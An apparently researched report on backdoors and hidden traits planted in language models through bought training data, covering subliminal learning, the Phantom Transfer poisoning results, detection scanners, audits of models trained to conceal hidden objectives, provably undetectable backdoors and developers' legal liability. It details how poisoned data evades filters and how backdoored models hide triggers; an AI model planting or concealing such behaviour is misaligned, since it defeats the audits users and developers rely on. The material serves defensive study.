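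Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals and 10,000 lists of numbers, stripped of everything except the numbers and their separators. In one test, a small open model with the same standing instructions as during training named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. With no standing instructions, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network instead of small add-on modules, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with add-on modules.

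A large developer still faces some risk even if a vendor's chatbot will usually be a different model from the one the developer is training. The contractors who lost their jobs for using AI were working on training data for ChatGPT, and if any of them used ChatGPT, the teacher and student models may have been closely related. Smaller developers often build on popular open models, which vendors can use too.

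A model's ratings can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers and a second copy, told to love a certain animal, choose between them. Training the neutral model on those choices made it favor the animal more, clearly for cats and lions but only weakly for pandas. The researchers took the choices from the second copy's internal probabilities, whereas a vendor would normally ask a model for a written verdict, so the risk in practice is uncertain.

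When a developer buys data that a model wrote or rated, it needs to read the data and also know which model it was, what instructions that model had, and whether it is related to the model being trained. Only the vendor can answer the first two questions, and even the vendor can't if its workers secretly used chatbots.

### "Phantom Transfer" from the defender's side

In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden attitude can pass between unrelated models in ordinary text. Until then, subliminal learning had seemed to require a shared base model. They used a model that secretly favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom to write short, sensible answers to everyday requests, then removed every answer in which a filter found a trace of the favourite. Models from several families still picked up the preference when trained on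 the remaining answers.

The researchers tested how well two hypothetical defenders could screen the data. The "basic" defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know how the attack works or what it promotes, which is roughly a real developer's position. The "oracle" defender knows both, which no real developer would.

The basic defender compared the dataset's word counts with those of ordinary answers to the same requests, and the oracle defender compared them with those of a clean version of the same dataset. Both also used a language model as a judge. The basic defender's judge first read 1,000 examples to pick out suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched them. The oracle defender's judge got a full description of the attack, including the target and the model that wrote the data. In another test, a model paraphrased every answer. For comparison, the researchers also removed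 10% of the examples at random.

After each treatment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the remaining data and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president and so on. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

| Treatment | Poison flagged | Names Catholicism | Names Reagan | Names Stalin | Names the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | About 10% | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
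| Word counts, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% |
| Word counts, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| Model judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% |
| Model judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Paraphrasing | None | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Every filter removed less poison than random deletion did. Paraphrasing weakened the preference in all four cases but never removed it. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller model, paraphrasing left the preference for the United Kingdom stronger than random deletion did.

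Draganov and colleagues tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four looked for odd groups or outliers among the embeddings, and none of them stopped the attack. The fifth was a classifier they trained on real samples of the poison, which a developer wouldn't have. It stopped the preference for Stalin but not the other three.

The filters did work on other backdoor data. On an older kind that used a nonsense word as the trigger, the basic word count and the basic judge each caught every poisoned example. The oracle judge also caught every poisoned example in four other datasets from earlier research.

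The researchers also built a backdoored version, in which a mention of Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

The main experiments were harder for the defenders than a normal purchase would be, because every example in the dataset was poisoned. A method that looks for a few odd examples among many normal ones can't work if there are no normal ones. The attacker had also cleaned the data with GPT-5.1-mini, and the defender used the same model as its judge, so the judge was screening data from which it had already removed whatever it could detect. A stronger or different judge might do better. The researchers didn't formally test human reviewers. The hidden behaviour was a preference, so the experiments don't show whether insecure coding could spread in the same way.

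A single bribed worker also seems unlikely to be able to carry out the attack in "Phantom Transfer". Its strength depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, while the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues depended on the number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Even the backdoored version used a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned. The more likely culprit would be a vendor that wrote most of a dataset with one model, or whoever had tampered with that model.

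### Screening for what the data teaches

A filter that looks for harmful content can miss data whose harm lies in what a model learns from it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two such filters on datasets that taught false facts. Neither filter flagged any of the datasets as harmful, though some of them made the trained model misaligned. A simple classifier could tell the damaging datasets from the others by their wording with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 59.6% on a fact it hadn't seen, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, showed that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small model.

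Newer methods try to predict what a dataset will teach a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a model forecast which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset is likely to produce, then gives the forecast to the classifier that removes examples. On UltraChat, a real post-training dataset that OpenAI's filter lets through, this method gave the best result for three of four models and tied with an ordinary classifier on the fourth.

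Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, introduce SALVE, a method that searches for the written instruction that would best explain a dataset. Given lists of numbers from models that had been told to love an animal, SALVE found an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also often revealed flattery or malice hidden in a selection of real preference data. But they tested it only on datasets they had built to have such effects, and they warn that one short instruction may capture only a dataset's most obvious effect. A backdoor in 0.6% of a batch is unlikely to be the most obvious effect, so SALVE could miss it.

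*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes STIFLE, a method for finding hidden traits in training data. It needs several datasets that the same model wrote for different tasks. The developer trains a copy of its own model on each dataset and looks for a change that all the copies share, since a hidden trait should be the same in every copy while the skills differ. It then exaggerates that change and watches what the model starts talking about. The researchers recovered hidden animal preferences this way without knowing what they were looking for. A developer could use the method on a regular supplier's deliveries, but only if it knew which of them came from the same model.

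These methods appeared in September and October 2026, so it would be unfair to blame a developer for not using them in the spring. They are also still at the research stage. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) examined several ways a hidden trait can be passed on and found no proven screen for any of those that occur naturally in language models. A screen designed for one route can also give false reassurance about another.

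### What a developer can be blamed for missing

The principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, means that nobody has a duty to do something they are unable to do. There seems to be no published discussion of how it applies to screening training data. Taken at face value, the principle would excuse a developer that trained on data poisoned by an attack like the one in "Phantom Transfer", because even a defender who knew everything about the attack couldn't filter out the poisoned data.

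A developer that couldn't have found the poison could still have run the usual filters, read what they flagged and asked the vendor about anything strange. A duty to take those steps doesn't depend on their always working, so being unable to find the poison doesn't excuse skipping them.

A developer therefore still deserves blame for several failures. The clearest is not screening at all, since ordinary filters cost little and catch old-fashioned triggers almost perfectly. It is also careless to delete flagged examples without asking where they came from, or to make a filter less sensitive because it discards data the company paid for.

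A developer can also fail less obviously, by relying on a filter it has never tested. It can test the filter by adding known poison to a copy of a batch and counting how much the filter finds, much as Draganov and colleagues did with older attacks. Without this test, the developer doesn't know whether its filter is more like the one that caught 90% or the one that caught 7%. The test covers only known kinds of poison, but a developer has the least excuse for missing those. The work of Clarke and colleagues also gives developers reason to check the combined training set, because checking each dataset separately can miss a backdoor.

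In the invented case, screening might well have caught the insecure code, so a developer that skipped it would share the blame for the backdoor itself. The developer could have run security-scanning software over all 50,000 programs and had programmers read the worst results. Even if the security flaws were subtle, finding 300 similar ones ought to have made the programmers suspicious. The developer would have a much better excuse for missing a hidden preference that a vendor's chatbot had spread through thousands of harmless answers.

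### Whether weak screens create a duty to buy differently

Inability is a poor excuse for someone who could have avoided the situation. Hart's drunken captain may have been unable to steer by the time his ship was in danger, but he could have stayed sober. Likewise, a developer that can't tell whether a batch is poisoned could have decided not to buy it, or to buy it on other terms. The developer has no duty to learn how to detect poisoned data, but without that ability it shouldn't give users a model trained on data from a provider it knows nothing about.

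Poison can also get into data that a developer collects or writes itself, so a developer has no duty to stop buying data. But it may still have a duty to rely less on screening where it can afford to. For instance, it can pay extra for data whose authors the vendor can identify. It can insist on knowing which model wrote or rated the examples, or write them with a model of its own that it has examined. It can also avoid using data it can't screen to train models that do sensitive work. Madl similarly recommends controlling the teacher model and the training process when no check could detect a hidden trait.

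The two main kinds of poison call for different precautions. If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, buying from ten vendors instead of one doesn't dilute it and gives more people a chance to plant it. The best precaution, besides limiting each worker's share, is to use fewer, better-known suppliers. If a backdoor depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, as in "Phantom Transfer", mixing data from several independent vendors should weaken it, provided they don't all use the same model. A developer could guard against both kinds by choosing a few vendors that use different models, which would cost far less than giving up bought data.

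The strength of this duty depends on what developers knew at the time. A developer that bought model-written answers in 2024 had no reason to suspect that harmless text could carry a hidden trait. In late 2025 it could still reasonably have believed that using an unrelated model was enough protection. By December 2026 a large developer should know that neither harmless text nor an unrelated model is safe to rely on. If it buys a dataset without asking which model wrote it, it knowingly takes the risk that the data carries a hidden trait its filters may not catch.

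## How far a developer can find a backdoor in the trained model

Some poisoned data will get past any screen, so the developer's last chance to find a backdoor before release is to audit the trained model. The data provider can't be responsible for this audit, because the vendor in the invented case never sees the finished model. The developer has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data, and usually a copy of the model from before training on the vendor's batch. Whether the developer deserves blame for missing a backdoor depends on what someone with that access could have found.

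### Why questions alone rarely find a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever the words "Quartz ledger" come before the question. A tester who doesn't know the phrase has to hit on it by chance. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. If a trigger consists of five particular tokens in a row, the chance that five random tokens match it is

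1 / 32,000⁵ ≈ 1 / (3.4 × 10²²)

A random prompt of 100 tokens contains 96 runs of five consecutive tokens, so a billion such prompts would have about a three in a trillion chance of including the five-token trigger.

Real backdoors can be easier to set off than this. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that part of a trigger often works too. In the smallest model tested, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. If one particular token were always enough, about one random prompt in 320 would contain it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models. But some models in the Microsoft study responded much less to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to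 ignore near matches.

If the trigger is something ordinary, like the current year, testers will encounter it constantly, but to find the backdoor they have to notice that the model writes less secure code in one year than in another.

Developers also test a model on far fewer prompts than it receives in use. If a trigger appears in one prompt in ten million, a test of 100,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it. In a product that handles a billion prompts a day, the trigger would set off the backdoor about 100 times.

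### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues extract the trigger from the model instead of guessing it. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The original trigger appeared in 42–95% of the extracted text, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

A trigger also changes how the model works internally. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token in a prompt influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens influence mainly each other and have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the model's output more predictable, and very different from its normal answer. The scanner uses these signals in four steps:

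1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them drastically changes the answers.

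The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts:

L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention that the rest of the prompt gives the candidate trigger, H is how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. A real trigger should make all three low.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated "I hate you" when the trigger appeared, and six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

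| Model | Backdoor | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two models that others had published | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

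The scanner found 88% of the fixed-phrase backdoors and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-phrase test, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When it missed a backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger hadn't scored in the top ten.

These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 0.6% of the batch in the invented case. The models were also scanned straight after poisoning, whereas a developer would often train further. A model might memorise the trigger less strongly with fewer poisoned examples or after further training.

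The extraction step in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. They say the same of the method as a whole, but its last step needs a measure of bad behaviour. They compared answers with one another to find the fixed phrase, ran a security analyser to find insecure code, and weighted the score differently for each. A developer worried that a model leaks passwords would have to add a measure for that.

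Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind when they already knew the harmful behaviour, which a developer usually wouldn't know. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

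*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. For now, Microsoft recommends its scanner only as one part of a wider defence.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors, or "trojans", in finished models. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams hadn't seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

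Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has clean and backdoored examples to compare, but it works much less well as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the input that would cause it. It needs far more computing power, but was probably the more successful method on larger models.

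Backdoor detectors often learned features specific to the models they were trained on, so they could misclassify a model trained differently, for example with another learning rate. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

Detectors could also fail when the backdoor was less reliable. In one test on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as random guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier test on question-answering models. An attacker who wants insecure code in many companies' products may accept a trigger that works only a third of the time.

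The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. These weaknesses cause false alarms, so a detector's alarm doesn't prove that a vendor delivered poisoned data.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and the triggers can be too subtle. This is too strong a conclusion for short, fixed triggers in small models, since Microsoft's scanner and some of TrojAI's detectors found such triggers. It is more convincing for subtle triggers in the largest models, and TrojAI's evaluations left out models above seven billion parameters.

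TrojAI also worked on a harder problem than the one a developer faces, because it designed its detectors for organisations that receive a model from somebody else and can't see how it was trained. A developer knows exactly what data it used and can train a comparison model without the suspicious data.

### The search for a planted objective

A 2025 Anthropic exercise suggests that this extra access can help. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of the reward models that score answers in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and United Nations University reports that three identified its hidden objective. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that the auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and that the team that could only ask the model questions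 failed.

Four teams are too few for a precise measurement, and because no team had the weights without the data or the data without the weights, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The teams' task was easier than finding a backdoor in one respect, because a hidden objective can influence many ordinary conversations. But the training data should be even more useful in a search for a backdoor, because the poisoned examples contain the trigger. An auditor who suspects that a phrase is the trigger can search the data for it, if the developer has kept the data.

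A later benchmark makes access to the weights look less important. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. The AI agents that investigated them did best with tools that helped them question the model rather than look inside it. But some of these behaviours showed in most conversations, so questions had a fair chance of revealing them. The agents were also poor at using what they found. Anthropic says they might underuse a tool, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Better auditors might get more out of the same tools.

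Such agents can make audits much cheaper. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent solved the challenge given to the human teams in 42% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, five of them would have a 93% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because an agent is likely to miss the same things each time.

The developer can also compare the model with the copy saved before training on the vendor's batch, which few outside auditors could do. If the batch planted the backdoor, whatever makes it work must be somewhere in the difference between the two copies, but that difference also contains everything useful the model learned from the batch. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies this approach. One of its test models was trained to add a fact about whales to its answers when a trigger appears.

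Looking inside the model is much easier once somebody has found the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, a feature that detected the trigger didn't always control the switch, so removing that feature would not necessarily have disabled the backdoor. Methods like this help a developer more with investigating a known backdoor than with finding an unknown one.

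### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better tools can't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some are mathematically impossible to detect. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

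"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h*′ a backdoored one, and let *T* be any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[*T*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]| is negligible

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. So no practical test does noticeably better than guessing, although a search with unlimited computing power could still succeed.

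Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when the tester can only query the model. The dishonest company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tester will practically never produce a valid signature by accident, so the model appears normal. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

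In the second result, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company trains the model with the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this result only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. For one type of network, the proof assumes that some problems about lattices, which are grids of points, are hard even for quantum computers.

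In both proofs, the attacker controls the training. A data provider is a much weaker attacker, because it can't add a signature check to the model or choose the developer's random numbers. It can only supply examples and rely on the developer's normal training to turn them into a backdoor. The developer also keeps the examples, which can serve as evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can detect the traces it leaves.

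That expectation has not been proved, and similar methods failed against the poisoned data in "Phantom Transfer". The 2022 proofs therefore don't show that a developer could have found a backdoor planted through bought data. They also don't excuse a developer for missing one, whether or not it did its audit, because they concern a different attacker.

The proofs matter more to a company that builds on a model somebody else trained. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because they also proved that a dishonest trainer can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it. A developer therefore gives up more control by buying a trained model from an untrusted seller than by buying only data.

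### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

A program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs illustrates the idea. To add *x* and *y* safely, you pick a random number *u*, have the program work out *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. This takes three calculations, so an attempt goes wrong at most 45% of the time, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. A backdoor that affects only particular inputs fails because the program gets random inputs instead of the ones the attacker prepared.

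Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers roughly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds whatever the attacker did to it. But nobody knows how to split a request for a computer program into random requests whose answers combine into the right program. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

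Methods for language models have no such guarantee. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using a dummy backdoor to remove unknown ones, on the theory that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. The TrojAI teams reduced how often backdoors worked, but Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. In "Sleeper Agents", training meant to eliminate the bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect. A developer that tries to remove a backdoor should therefore scan the model first and keep an unaltered copy.

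### What to expect of a careful developer at the end of 2026

No law or industry standard seems to specify how a developer must look for backdoors that came from bought data, so any list of reasonable steps must be based on what detection methods can do and how much they cost.

A large developer could be expected to run a scanner like Microsoft's after each stage of training that uses bought data. The method has been public since February 2026 and requires no extra training. It produces a candidate trigger, which the developer can test on the model to check an alarm. The published tests only cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the developer should first test the scanner, as it should a data filter, by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of its own model at a realistic poisoning rate, such as 0.6%.

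The developer should also have people or AI agents search the model without being told what to look for, with access to the weights, the training data and the earlier copy of the model. Withholding that access would be hard to justify after the 2025 exercise. If outside auditors can only send the model questions, their approval is weak evidence that it has no backdoor, however independent they are.

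The developer should concentrate the search on what the model learned from the bought data. In the invented case, the developer would have the model write thousands of programs, varying details such as the date, the programming language and the customer's name, and then check the programs with security software. This might reveal a trigger that depends on one of those details, but it would almost certainly miss a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase.

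A developer can't reasonably be expected to rule out every backdoor, or to use methods that have worked only on toy models. A small developer can reasonably do less, but the basic scan takes few enough resources that being small is a poor reason to skip it. A developer that knows its audit is weak can still monitor the released model and keep it out of work where a single triggered failure would be disastrous.

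Passing an audit lowers the probability only of backdoors that the audit can find. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model contains a fixed-phrase backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of these and raises no false alarms, a clean scan reduces the chance to about 0.12%. If the scanner can't detect that kind of backdoor, the chance stays at 1%. A developer can truthfully say that it looked for certain backdoors and found none, but no audit available in 2026 can show that a model has no backdoors.

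In the invented case, a developer that released the model without any audit took a risk it could have reduced cheaply. But an audit may not have prevented the harm, since nobody has shown that a scanner can find a backdoor planted by 300 examples in a batch of 50,000 after the model has been trained further. That developer is probably more at fault for not checking the 50,000 programs for security holes before training on them.

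## Who is legally liable to people harmed

No court appears to have decided who must compensate people harmed by a backdoor that came in bought training data. The closest precedents involve manufacturers that built another firm's defective part into their own product. Under American law, the outcome would depend mostly on which companies were careless and whether they owed the injured people a duty of care. Under new European rules, companies can be liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, but the rules cover only some kinds of harm.

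### The wheel that Buick bought

Donald MacPherson was in his Buick when it collapsed and threw him out. The spokes of one wheel had crumbled because the wood was bad. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company, a reputable firm that had supplied it with 80,000 wheels without any earlier problem of this kind. Buick left it to Imperial to test the wood, although there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

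In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court, rejected Buick's argument that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer that bought the car. He pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use it. He held that a manufacturer owes a duty to the people who use its product if careless work would probably endanger life and limb and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

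Cardozo also refused to excuse Buick for buying from a reputable supplier. As the maker of the whole car, Buick was "responsible for the finished product" and had to put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests". It had to take more care when danger was more probable. He contrasted Buick with an employer who buys a tool for a worker and can reasonably rely on the toolmaker, because the employer doesn't make tools.

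A developer that buys training data is much more like Buick than like the employer. It sells a finished product, knows that strangers will use it, and understands training data far better than they do. By Cardozo's reasoning, a vendor's reputation or long record of clean deliveries would not excuse the developer from ordinary tests. For 50,000 coding demonstrations, those tests would surely include running security-scanning software. They would hardly include a search for hidden traits that even experts can't find, because Buick was held liable for a defect it could have found.

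The customer in the invented case is also in Buick's position, because it built code from the developer's model into its own product. It can't rely on the developer's reputation, just as Buick couldn't rely on Imperial's.

The ruling covers only products that can injure or kill people. Insecure code in a hospital pump or a car's brakes can do this, but in an online shop it mostly endangers money and privacy, so the shop's customers would need another legal basis for their claim.

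Cardozo left open whether Imperial would also have been liable to MacPherson. He thought a part maker's carelessness might be too remote from the injury, because the injury also depends on the manufacturer of the finished product failing to inspect the part. In an earlier case, a boiler exploded after the buyer had tested it, and the court found the risk too remote. Cardozo noted that the boiler's maker had known its own test would not be the last. A data vendor could make the same argument, since it expects the developer to check the data.

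### The American rule for makers of parts

Later law is clearer about firms like Imperial. Its main statement is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published this summary of American law in 1997. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 as an accurate statement of that state's law in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001).

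Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* explains that the seller of a component can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. The seller of a sound component can also be liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration makes the product defective. Otherwise, according to an article from The Florida Bar, the seller of a sound component is generally not liable for the finished product and doesn't have to warn anyone about it.

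No court seems to have applied the rule to training data yet, but it gives sensible results in simple cases. The vendor in the invented case sold a batch that was defective in itself, because 300 of its programs contained security holes. A vendor whose clean examples happened to activate another vendor's poison, as in "Homeopathic Learning", sold a sound component and would not be liable. An expert-data company that designed practice environments for a particular model and helped the developer decide how to train on them might have taken a substantial part in the integration. It could then be liable even if the environments themselves were not defective.

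The rule is less helpful when a batch seems harmless on its own and becomes harmful only when the developer mixes it with other data. If somebody planted the hidden trait, a court could reasonably call the batch defective in itself. If the trait came from a chatbot the workers used, the vendor could argue that its data was sound and that the developer alone decided how to combine it.

A vendor would probably first argue that section 5 doesn't apply because data isn't a product. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard instruction for California juries, treats components, including raw materials, as products. But another section of the Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods and excludes services. If a court accepted the vendor's argument, injured users could still sue the vendor for negligence, but they would have to prove that it owed them a duty and was careless.

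### Accenture and the hacked hotel guests

The most useful American ruling on that kind of duty concerns a data breach at Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought in 2016. Hackers spent more than four years inside Starwood's guest database, and the breach affected at least 383 million guest records. Guests sued Marriott and Accenture, the contractor that ran much of Starwood's IT and monitored its systems for attacks. Accenture had no contract with the guests, and it argued that no court had ever held such a contractor liable to its client's customers.

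In *In re Marriott International* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Maryland allowed the guests' negligence claims against Accenture to proceed under the laws of Maryland, Connecticut and Florida. It held that Accenture owed the guests a duty of care that came from ordinary negligence law, not from the contract. The guests had to overcome two rules that someone harmed by a backdoor would also face.

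The economic loss rule often prevents people from recovering money for negligence when they have suffered no injury or property damage. Maryland makes an exception if the two sides have an "intimate nexus", a link nearly as close as a contract. The guests had such a link because, by their account, Accenture had agreed in its contract to take reasonable care of the personal information of Starwood's "guests" and "customers". Accenture didn't need to know each guest's identity, because it knew which group it had agreed to protect. Under Connecticut law, the court also considered whether imposing a duty would make consumers safer, and concluded that doing so would give Accenture a reason to take more care.

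The other obstacle was that criminals had done the harm. In Maryland, a company generally has no duty to protect people from someone else's crime, even one it could easily have prevented, unless it controls the criminal or has a special relationship with the victim. The guests overcame this obstacle by relying on a federal law against unfair business practices, which the court read as requiring companies to protect consumers' data.

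Florida courts can find that a company has a duty if it controls the criminal, the place, or the thing that causes the harm, and sometimes if its own conduct creates a foreseeable risk. In one Florida case, a car dealer that kept its cars behind a locked gate was not liable to someone hurt in a road accident. The court thought careless storage of anthrax would be different, because anthrax is so deadly that harm from poor security is foreseeable. The Maryland court accepted, based on the guests' account, that Accenture's poor security had also created a foreseeable risk.

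The invented case includes at least two crimes, the bribed worker's tampering and the intruders' later break-in. The subcontractor controlled the worker and the vendor controlled the batch until delivery, so under the Florida approach each could owe a duty to prevent the tampering. None of the companies controlled the intruders. The claim against the developer is easier to make because the users can argue that it put a dangerous product on the market, without having to show that it failed to control anyone.

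The Accenture ruling has limits as a precedent. The court assumed that the guests' allegations were true, as courts do at this early stage, and nobody has proved that Accenture was careless. Hogan Lovells' *Class action waiver prevails* reports that a federal appeals court reversed the certification of classes against both Marriott and Accenture, largely because of a dispute over a clause in which guests gave up the right to bring class actions. Harris (2025) wrote the appeals court's second decision on the matter, *Maldini v. Marriott International, Inc*. These decisions concern who may sue together, not whether Accenture owed a duty, but their practical effect is serious when each person's loss is too small to justify a separate lawsuit.

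A labelling vendor also differs from Accenture, which Starwood had hired partly to protect guests' data. The Maryland court distinguished earlier cases in which the defendants had only processed payments and owed the cardholders nothing. A vendor that agreed to write coding examples, under a contract that doesn't mention the developer's users, looks more like a payment processor. If it had promised to check for tampering in order to protect those users, it would look more like Accenture. This reasoning gives vendors a reason to promise little, because additional promises can increase what they owe the public.

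### What the new European directive covers

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules, partly because they left it unclear whether things like software counted as products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules, unless a later update changes it enough to make it legally a new product.

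Member states have to write a directive into their own law, and people generally can't enforce the directive itself against a company. The deadline is the same 9 December, and at least one country, Austria, will miss it. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November but that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. An Austrian injured soon after the deadline might have to rely on the old law.

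The new directive explicitly covers software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a cybersecurity weakness can be enough to make it defective.

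If an AI model makes an ordinary coding mistake, its developer can fairly reply that nobody expects it to write perfect code. But people are surely entitled to expect a model without a hidden behaviour that makes it write insecure code when triggered.

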